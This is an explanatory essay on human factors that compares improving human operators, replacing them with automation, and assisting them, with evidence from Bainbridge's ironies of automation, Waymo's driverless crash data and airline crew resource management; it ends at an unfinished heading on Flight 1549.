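# Improving Human Operators or Replacing Them as Routes to Safety

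## What improving, replacing and assisting an operator mean

When people make dangerous mistakes at a task, there are three broad ways to make it safer: make the people better at it, hand it to a machine, or have people and machines share it. Psychologists and engineers have argued over the choice since the middle of the twentieth century, at first about aircraft and industrial plants and more recently about cars, medical scans and artificial intelligence (AI). In their field, known as human factors, an "operator" is the person who does a safety-critical task or is answerable for it, such as a driver, a pilot, a radiologist or a reviewer of online content. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design chapter *Automation* (2003) uses "automation" to mean that a device carries out on its own a function that a person used to carry out.

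A driver on a motorway, for example, has to keep the car in its lane, hold a safe distance from the car ahead and notice when something goes wrong on the road. Drivers get tired, look at their phones and misjudge speeds. To improve the operator, a government can demand more training, limit working hours or put up clearer signs. To replace the operator, a company can build a car that drives itself and needs nobody inside to catch its errors as they happen. This is full automation, and it can cover the whole task or only one class of cases, such as motorways in good weather.

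The third route, assisting the operator, takes two forms that are easy to confuse. In partial automation, the car steers and brakes while the driver monitors it and takes over when necessary. In the other form, the driver drives while the car monitors the driver and brakes if a collision is close. Most of the problems described below arise in partial automation.

Reducing errors is only one reason to improve operators. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that the field treats variation in what people do as a liability to be controlled through training, procedures and automation. People also vary what they do to cope with events that no procedure covers, and the paper argues that few of the field's usual remedies would work without this. The argument is one of principle and does not establish how often improvisation prevents accidents and how often it causes them. Even so, it means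 that counting only human errors overstates the benefit of replacing a person with a machine.

### From lists of abilities to levels of automation

An early and influential approach was to give each part of a job to whichever does it better, the human or the machine. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) contains the comparison that engineers still call the Fitts list. Ten psychologists wrote the report to advise a US government board on the future of air traffic control. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, drawing on long experience and reasoning from particular cases to general rules. They judged machines faster, more powerful, and better at routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing several things at once.

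The psychologists wisely hedged the list, because nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), the leading AI model now correctly answers roughly 94% of a set of doctoral-level science questions, while human experts correctly answer about 65%. If work is assigned by ability alone, the human share keeps shrinking, and nothing in the method ensures that what remains is a job a person can do.

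Fitts and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. One of the four designs they considered was an automatic system with a human monitor who would take over in an emergency. They judged monitoring to be one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, and they pointed out that a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot decide well in an emergency. They advised having machines monitor people instead, for instance with equipment that makes it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with people moving the traffic and mostly automatic machinery guarding against collisions. In the foreword, the committee chairman warned that readers might dispute the low opinion of human monitors, and he left the matter to experiments. Psychologists have since run many of them.

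Later writers replaced the two columns with a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In the version that most later authors reproduce, the computer at the lower levels offers a set of options, then a shorter set, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it acts if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts, and the person finds out afterwards, if at all.

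A single scale of automation doesn't show which part of a task the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan does much of the analysis but makes none of the decisions, while an autopilot carries out actions that the pilot chose. The paper also points out that automation changes the work people do as well as taking some of it away, which the Fitts list left out.

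The split has some experimental support. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Automation helped most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. When it failed, people recovered worse if the design had removed them from that part of the task. This is weak evidence on which to design a power station, and Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, agree with other critics that models based on levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. It is therefore safer to use the levels to describe automation than to predict its effects.

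Driving has the best-known vocabulary of this kind. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines levels 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the system at once |
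| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stay ready to take over when the system asks or plainly fails |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and brings the car to a safe state if something fails | Nothing, while those conditions hold |

SAE International reserves "full" for level 5, a car that can drive itself on any road a person could manage. Under the definitions above, however, level 4 is also full automation for a class of cases, and levels 2 and 3 are partial automation. At levels 2 and 3 the driver is a human backstop, a person the safety plan relies on to catch the machine's errors or take over when it fails.

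SAE International defines its levels of driving automation by the role the design expects of each party. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it", so the levels specify who should be paying attention even if nobody is. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. It is close to the kind of machine Fitts and colleagues had asked for, one that monitors a person.

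### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why the leftover job is a bad one. It is mainly about process plants, where operators keep temperatures, flows and pressures within limits, and takes some examples from the flight deck.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and wants to design the operator out. The designer automates whatever he or she knows how to automate and leaves the operator with the remaining tasks, an arbitrary collection that no one planned as a job. Taking away the easy parts of the work makes the hard parts harder. The operator's two remaining duties are to watch the machine and to take over when it goes wrong.

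Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator changes a setting with few movements, and the plant moves smoothly to its new state. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the plant oscillates around the target. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who spend enough time only watching become like inexperienced ones. Takeovers also usually come when something is already wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual.

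Operators' knowledge also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has had no time to do this and must act on very little information.

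The operator's remaining task is to monitor the machine. Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war research on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can keep visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator is also asked to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check each step and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

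Bainbridge therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

The argument is backed by a handful of studies and some knowledge of industrial plants, and it does not estimate the size of any effect. Bainbridge also limited its scope. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down and nobody has to take over. If a failure runs its course in seconds, no operator could help, and she held that the automatic response must then be reliable or, where the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not exist. If alarms come many times a day, operators get practice in their normal work. The argument applies most strongly where failures are rare, a person has some time to act and the system cannot simply stop. Her example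 was an aircraft in flight. A car that can pull over is a different case, which is one reason why evidence from flying does not apply to driving without further argument.

Later reviewers have mostly agreed with her. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. Strauch (2017) titled his reassessment *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

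### How a human backstop fails

A human backstop needs different abilities depending on the plan. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three demands, in rising order of difficulty. In the first, the person must take over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. In the second, the person must spot the machine's errors and decide whether to overrule it. In the third, the person must correct the errors and leave the good output alone, well enough that the two together do better than either would separately.

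Bainbridge's argument combines several kinds of failure that are better treated separately. One is *automation complacency*, which means checking a machine less than its real error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. For example, a radiologist reads scans after software has marked the suspicious areas. The software has been right for months, so the radiologist now glances where he or she used to search. The definition refers to the real error rate because light checking of a machine that almost never errs may be a sensible use of time.

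Suppose instead that the radiologist studies the scan carefully, doubts one of the machine's marks, and accepts it anyway. This is *automation bias*, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. It overlaps with complacency when the machine fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too. Broadly, though, a complacent radiologist has not looked hard enough, whereas automation bias involves relying on the machine's answer instead of one's own judgement.

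The *out-of-the-loop problem* occurs when a person who has not been following what a machine was doing takes over from it slowly or poorly. It arises mostly in tasks that unfold over time, such as driving and flying. Some authors use the phrase more broadly. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) counts all monitoring and supervision of automated systems as out-of-the-loop work, including merely accepting or rejecting a computer's proposals. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it identifies a problem that even a perfectly skilled and willing person can have.

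The last two faults concern ability. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from which the person would have learned it. Bainbridge worried about never-skilling in later generations of operators some decades before the term existed.

Measuring a person's unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task with the machine switched off, helps to tell these faults apart. A complacent radiologist reads well again without the software, and so does a biased one, who no longer has any advice to follow. Deskilled and never-skilled radiologists both read badly without it, but only the deskilled one has a better record from earlier years.

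Each fault has a different remedy. An employer who suspects complacency can slip known errors into the real work and see whether people catch them. Having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's may reduce bias. A driver who is out of the loop needs warning and time to take over. Deskilling calls for practice, perhaps through a practice floor, which is a minimum amount of recent unaided work that a person must do to stay qualified. Never-skilling calls for training in which the learner does the work before the machine does. A remedy for one fault can leave another untouched. Planted errors keep people looking but don't teach them what to look for, and hours of manual flying do little for a skilled pilot who has stopped reading the instruments. The World Economic Forum article likewise treats automation bias and the "deskilling cycle" as separate forces in the oversight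 of AI, though it says they compound each other. That is plausible, since someone who is losing the skill has less basis for disagreeing with the machine, but how much skill people lose has to be measured.

### What a second check is worth

An invented example shows how much these faults matter. Suppose 1,000 errors pass through a check. The machine misses 5%, or 50, and a person working alone misses 20%, or 200. When the two work together, an error counts as caught if either catches it.

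If the person's and the machine's misses are independent, the person catches 80% of the 50 errors the machine misses, the same share as of any other errors, and ten get through. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%, a fifth of what the machine misses alone. Safety plans that add a human reviewer are often implicitly based on something like this calculation.

But suppose the person catches only 30% of the errors the machine misses, rather than the 80% assumed in the plan. Then 35 errors survive, and the pair's miss rate is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, or 3.5%. The second check is still worth having, but it is less effective than planned.

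Any of the faults above could lower the catch rate from 80% to 30%. The rate could also fall through no fault of the person, because the cases the machine gets wrong, such as a faint tumour or an odd road layout, may be hard for people too. A person could miss 35 of those 50 cases and 165 of the other 950 and still have an unaided miss rate of exactly 20%. Good unaided performance on ordinary cases therefore does not prove that a backstop works. Whether it works depends on how well the person does on the cases the machine gets wrong, with the machine switched on.

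The calculation also favors the pair by assuming that the person can only add catches. Real operators can often overrule the machine when it is right. In the 3.5% case, the person catches 15 errors that the machine missed. If the person also dismisses more than 15 of the machine's 950 correct warnings, about 1.6% of them, the pair misses more than the machine alone. If their misses are independent, that threshold rises to 40 warnings, or about 4.2%. False alarms, which the example leaves out, would add further problems.

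If real pairs come close to 1%, the case for keeping a person beside the machine is strong. At 3.5% or worse, it may be better to put the effort into improving the machine or the person's skill. We need to examine the evidence from driving, flying, medical screening and content moderation to see which figure is nearer the truth, and when.

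## The case for replacing the operator, as with driverless cars

Replacing the operator has gone furthest in driving. Companies in the United States and China run taxis with nobody at the wheel, and one of them, Waymo, publishes enough safety data for outsiders to compare its cars with human drivers. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

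The argument for replacing drivers starts with the fact that people drive tired, drunk or while looking at their phones, and more training would not stop them because they usually know better already. Each new driver also has to learn from scratch, and what one driver learns from a near miss is not passed on to others. When engineers find a mistake in one driverless car, they can correct the software in all of them. Waymo compares the distance its cars had covered by June 2026 to 300 human lifetimes of driving, and a new car can draw on that experience from its first day.

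Bainbridge's argument also supports replacing the driver. At level 4, nobody has the leftover job she described, so no passenger has to stay alert, keep up a skill or take over in a hurry. A car on a city street can often just stop if something fails, an exception she allowed.

Supporters also argue that driverless cars should be compared with real human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept human drivers' safety record. Waymo cites a model from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That conclusion depends on the cars being safer than people when they are released,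 which has to be established by measurement.

### The 94% claim

Advocates often say that human error causes about 94% of crashes, as if a machine would prevent nearly all of them, without measuring whether it would. The figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a short summary by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between 2005 and 2007, the agency's investigators visited the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles and coded one "critical reason" for each. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of cases, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. Drivers most often failed to recognize a hazard, for example because they weren't looking, or made a bad decision, such as going too fast.

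The coding rule explains much of the result. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash likely, and is often the last failure in a chain. Suppose a driver enters a badly marked bend too fast on a wet road and slides off. Better markings, a lower speed limit or a barrier might each have prevented the injury, but the coder records driver error. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) quotes the agency's warning that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Studies that used other rules got different figures. Stanford CIS (2013), a law and technology centre at Stanford University, traced a figure of 95% to a 1980 British study that also counted pedestrians' errors, and one of 99% to a 2001 American study.

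None of these studies examined what a machine would have done in the driver's place. A machine can't get drunk, but it can still misread a road, and it can make mistakes that people rarely make. The investigators also coded some choices as errors, such as speeding, which a machine avoids only if its designers put safety ahead of a quick trip. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reanalysed the same survey in 2020. They estimated that cars with perfect perception and no drunkenness or fatigue would prevent only about a third of the crashes unless they also drove more cautiously than people do.

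The benefit could also exceed the 94% figure, since a careful car can sometimes avoid a crash that another driver starts. The figure is a reason to try replacement, but it can't be used to predict the result.

### Why Google skipped partial automation

Google could have sold a car that drove itself on motorways under a driver's supervision. In 2012 it lent such cars to employees from outside the project for their commutes. The employees promised in writing to watch the road the whole time and knew that a camera was filming them, but some soon stopped watching. In a 2015 progress report, Google described one who turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop on the back seat. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep.

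Google's engineers concluded that improving the system would not solve the problem, because people quickly trust a machine once they see it work. They gave up the supervised product and set out to build a car that needed no driver. Fitts and colleagues had warned against using people as monitors sixty years earlier. The trial is weak evidence, though, because it had no comparison group and Google released anecdotes rather than counts, so outsiders cannot tell how common the lapses were. Controlled studies of supervised driving systems give a better idea of their frequency.

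Skipping a stage is also expensive, because the company has no car to sell until the car can handle everything in its territory. Waymo took eleven years to reach that point in its first city. Ford also planned to go straight to driverless cars, but it closed its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 and now sells BlueCruise, a level 2 system that the driver must supervise.

Developers still rely on some human supervision, because test cars usually carry a safety driver. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a safety driver for May Mobility, a small American operator, fell asleep in Atlanta with one hand resting on the wheel. The hand prevented the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

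### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) published results for more than 220 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of March. It reported 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. In September Waymo updated the results to cover 271 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the percentages barely changed.

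| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected at human rates | Waymo's cars | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rates.

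Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not motorways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes the miles of both. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much Waymo cars drive there. It also raises the human injury-crash rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

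Without that last correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

The figure for serious injuries deserves more caution because it is based on three crashes. Waymo lists a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time, so the count may rise. Even with nine crashes, the reduction would be about 84%.

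The human rates include drunk drivers and old cars, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a modern car. Nobody has good figures for the miles that sober people drive, but insurance claims allow a partial comparison with modern cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo analysed claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap.

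### The insurers' study

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. IIHS has supplied some in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver.

Teoh and colleagues' main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report a dented bumper. They therefore read the companies' description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars.

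This gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and they counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

In Austin the rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the company reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark, so the early result looks like chance.

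Waymo's analysis shows one of the largest reductions in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%, compared with 71% in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues' data show the opposite order, with reductions of about 76% in San Francisco and 81% in Phoenix. The main reason is probably that the two analyses compare Waymo's cars with different groups of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues used drivers from the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the crowded streets that its cars use most, which makes the comparison closer to like-for-like but more dependent on a model of local risk. Both methods give large reductions, but the exact size depends on choices about which reasonable researchers differ.

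The study is not fully independent, because both the mileage and the crash descriptions come from Waymo. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort crashes from their descriptions, and it identified only 7 of the 26 in which the damage showed that the driverless car had hit something. The model's reading had shifted towards the operating company's account, and human readers might be swayed in the same way. This matters less for the overall crash rate, which depends more on how severe a crash was than on which vehicle hit the other.

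Jang also compared the types of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include every company. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were far more often the car in front. This fits the case for replacement, since running off the road and misjudging a turn are typical failures of attention and judgement.

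The results are all for Waymo, the only American operator that publishes the driverless mileage needed for such a comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found that Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had a higher crash rate than Waymo. Cruise took its cars off the road in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path.

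### Empty cars, mapped streets and deaths

Driverless cars sometimes have nobody inside to be hurt, as was true of 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't show how well the car drives. Airbag deployments are a better test because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with a deployment fell by the same 82%.

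Empty trips weaken the comparison in another way, because they carry no passengers. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, as half of its crashed cars were, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile would shrink to about 64% per mile with a passenger aboard. This is a rough guess, because Waymo does not publish the share of empty miles.

The cars also drive only on streets the company has already mapped. Neither comparison includes motorways, and the cities get little snow. The evidence therefore supports replacing drivers for certain kinds of trips, which is the aim of level 4, and a new city or type of road needs new evidence. Atlanta is an encouraging example of a new city, where Waymo reports 87% fewer injury crashes over its first 8.6 million miles.

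Nobody can yet say whether the cars reduce deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over 271 million miles, and Waymo's cars would need to have had no more than one over that distance for the difference to be statistically clear. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, though not necessarily at fault. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to settle the question, and it does not report deaths separately. It points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A company's simulation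 of its own software is weaker evidence than its road record, but the large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely.

### When every car has the same driver

Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately. A thousand Waymo cars in effect share one driver, so one correction can improve all of them and one fault can affect all of them at once.

At the start of April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on motorways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. No ordinary failing of human drivers would stop so many cars in one city at once. A good average over past miles gives little assurance against such a failure, because a bad software update could come at any time. Waymo's published record also pools many versions of its software and does not show how much they differed.

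Corrections can also fail. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some of them drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The police can deal with an individual human driver who does this, but a fault in a fleet's software appears wherever there are school buses. Waymo sent out its fix quickly, as advocates of replacement say it should, but the Austin school district reported further violations afterwards.

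These failures barely show in the crash rates, because a car can break a rule or block a road without hitting anything. Understanding AI describes a case from October 2025 in which a Waymo strayed onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not equipped to drive on, and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver who swung out to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. The comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo, and both the company and police records count a vehicle's crashes only when something touches it.

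Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often at a red light or stop sign. Where the Waymo might have been at fault, it had nearly always stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stopped on the foot for more than eight minutes.

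The main exception was in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. Waymo says a human driver could not have braked as much as the car did, from 17 to 6 miles an hour, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with.

So the safe state that level 4 requires can be hard to reach. Stopping is usually the cautious choice, but on a motorway slip road it creates a hazard. Even so, Waymo's injury total includes every reported injury crash on ordinary streets in which another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo, and it is far below the human benchmark. The unresolved risk is a rare event that affects many cars at once, and 271 million miles of ordinary driving cannot show how large that risk is.

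### What the remote staff control

Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but remote workers help them. When the software meets something it cannot interpret, it can send a question to a worker, who sees the car's camera views. The worker can, for example, say whether a lane is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle. According to Waymo's 2024 account of the service, the software keeps control of the car throughout and does not rely on the worker's answer alone. The worker does not steer or brake in traffic, and nobody watches each car to prevent collisions. In early 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time, roughly one for every 40 cars.

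Unlike a level 2 driver, these workers are therefore not expected to prevent a collision in the next two seconds, so last-second interventions by them cannot explain the low crash rate. They help with slower problems, where the car's safety may still depend on a person's answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board described one such case from Austin in January 2026. The software prompted a remote worker to say whether a school bus ahead had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

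Outsiders can't easily study how much remote workers' help matters. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal crash files do not distinguish a remote worker who answers questions from one who drives the car. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of its driverless cars, while Cruise listed a remote operator. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

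A small remote staff is enough only while cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and they drove through thousands of them that day, but at some they first sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed. Cars waited at junctions and added to the jams until Waymo suspended the service.

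## The case for improving the operator, as in airline flying

Airlines have automated much of the work of flying, but they still put two pilots at the controls and have spent decades making those pilots better. Flying has become much safer in that time. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimated that a passenger's risk of dying worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

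People who favour investing in operators point first to emergencies that no designer foresaw. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could not move the control surfaces. The manufacturer had thought this too unlikely to need a procedure. The crew, helped by an instructor who happened to be a passenger, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the runway at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

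Smaller rescues may be common, but nobody investigates a flight on which the pilots dealt with a fault and landed normally. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) at NASA tried to count pilots' successes as well as their failures. Airliners made about 244 million flights in ten years, and pilots dealt with a malfunction on roughly 49 million of them, a fifth of the total. Human error played a part in about 310 accidents, which gives some 157,000 successes for each failure. This ratio has the opposite weakness to the 94% figure for driving, because most malfunctions are minor and it does not show how many of those flights would have crashed without a pilot.

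Pilots can also explain a decision afterwards and lose their licence over a bad one. But this advantage is smaller than it sounds, because people often reconstruct their reasons after the event, while software can keep an exact log and its manufacturer can answer for it in court. The claim that training can lower the human error rate is more important, since without it the case for people depends on a few famous rescues.

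### How airlines improved their crews

Crews can use a simulator to practise handling an engine fire, which would be too dangerous to start in the air and which most pilots will never face. The instructor can stop, explain the mistake and run the failure again. Airline pilots usually return for training and tests every six to twelve months, and those who fail cannot carry passengers until they pass. The sessions also give pilots some of the hand-flying practice they no longer get on automated flights. In 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) overhauled its simulator rules to match each training task to a suitable device, according to Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'*.

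Pilots adopted checklists after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its crew had taken off with the controls locked. With a checklist, a tired crew doesn't have to rely on memory, but only if they read it. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit skipped the checklist that would have reminded them to set the wing flaps. An automatic warning should then have sounded, but it had no electrical power, and 156 people died in the crash.

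By the 1970s investigators were finding crews who had all the information they needed and still crashed. In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while the crew worked on a landing-gear problem. The other two crew members mentioned the fuel but did not press the point, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, and United began the first full training programme in 1981.

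This training became known as crew resource management (CRM). It teaches captains to brief the crew and invite challenges, and junior pilots how to challenge a captain. A first officer who sees a problem states it, proposes a remedy and asks for a decision, then repeats the challenge more forcefully if the captain does not respond. The crew also divide the work so that one person is always flying the aircraft while another deals with any fault. They practise these skills on a complete simulated flight, then review a recording of it with an instructor.

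Airlines also needed to hear about mistakes that had not yet caused an accident. In 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had gone only to United's pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. This gives pilots some of the shared learning that advocates of driverless cars describe, though the lessons spread more slowly than a software update would.

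Such a system works only if pilots trust it. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 7,200 pilots, 76% of whom had briefly fallen asleep on duty in the previous month. Only a third said they routinely reported being too tired to fly, and many feared consequences at work if they did. A pilots' association commissioned the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. Still, the results suggest that punishment-free reporting works less well for fatigue than for a missed altitude.

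### What evaluations of crew training measured

Researchers have evaluated CRM mostly by its effects on attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. To measure attitudes, they ask pilots before and after the course whether, for example, a first officer should question a captain's decision. To measure behaviour, an observer in a simulator or a spare cockpit seat rates whether first officers do so. The behaviour ratings are better evidence, though crews know that someone is watching and raters often know who has had the training.

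CRM does well on these measures. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour and a medium one in knowledge. An earlier review of 58 evaluations, *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001), found similar benefits but could not establish whether they made flying safer. However, *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) reported that attitudes slipped back over time, even with refresher courses, and that a small minority of pilots rejected the training altogether.

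Helmreich and colleagues also held that accident rates could never show whether CRM works, because accidents are so rare and courses vary so much. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year and has one fatal accident in every five million flights would average one a decade. If CRM halved that rate, the airline would average one every twenty years, and nobody could tell the difference within a working lifetime.

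Pooling data from many airlines gives researchers more accidents to study but makes it harder to find the cause of any improvement. While crew training spread, engines became more reliable, and aircraft got automatic warnings of high ground and other aircraft. Autopilots, weather forecasts and air traffic control also improved. No group of airlines got only the new training or only the new equipment, so researchers cannot tell how much of the fall in deaths came from each.

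*Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) gives the best hint of CRM's effect, because it separates mishaps by kind of error. It covers 558 official reports on American airlines from 1983 to 2002. Mishaps involving poor crew interaction fell 68%, from 2.8 to 0.9 per ten million flights, as one would expect if CRM worked. But mishaps involving poor decisions fell by about as much, 71%, and better equipment could have made many of those decisions easier. CRM probably prevented some accidents, but nobody knows how many.

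### Flight 1549

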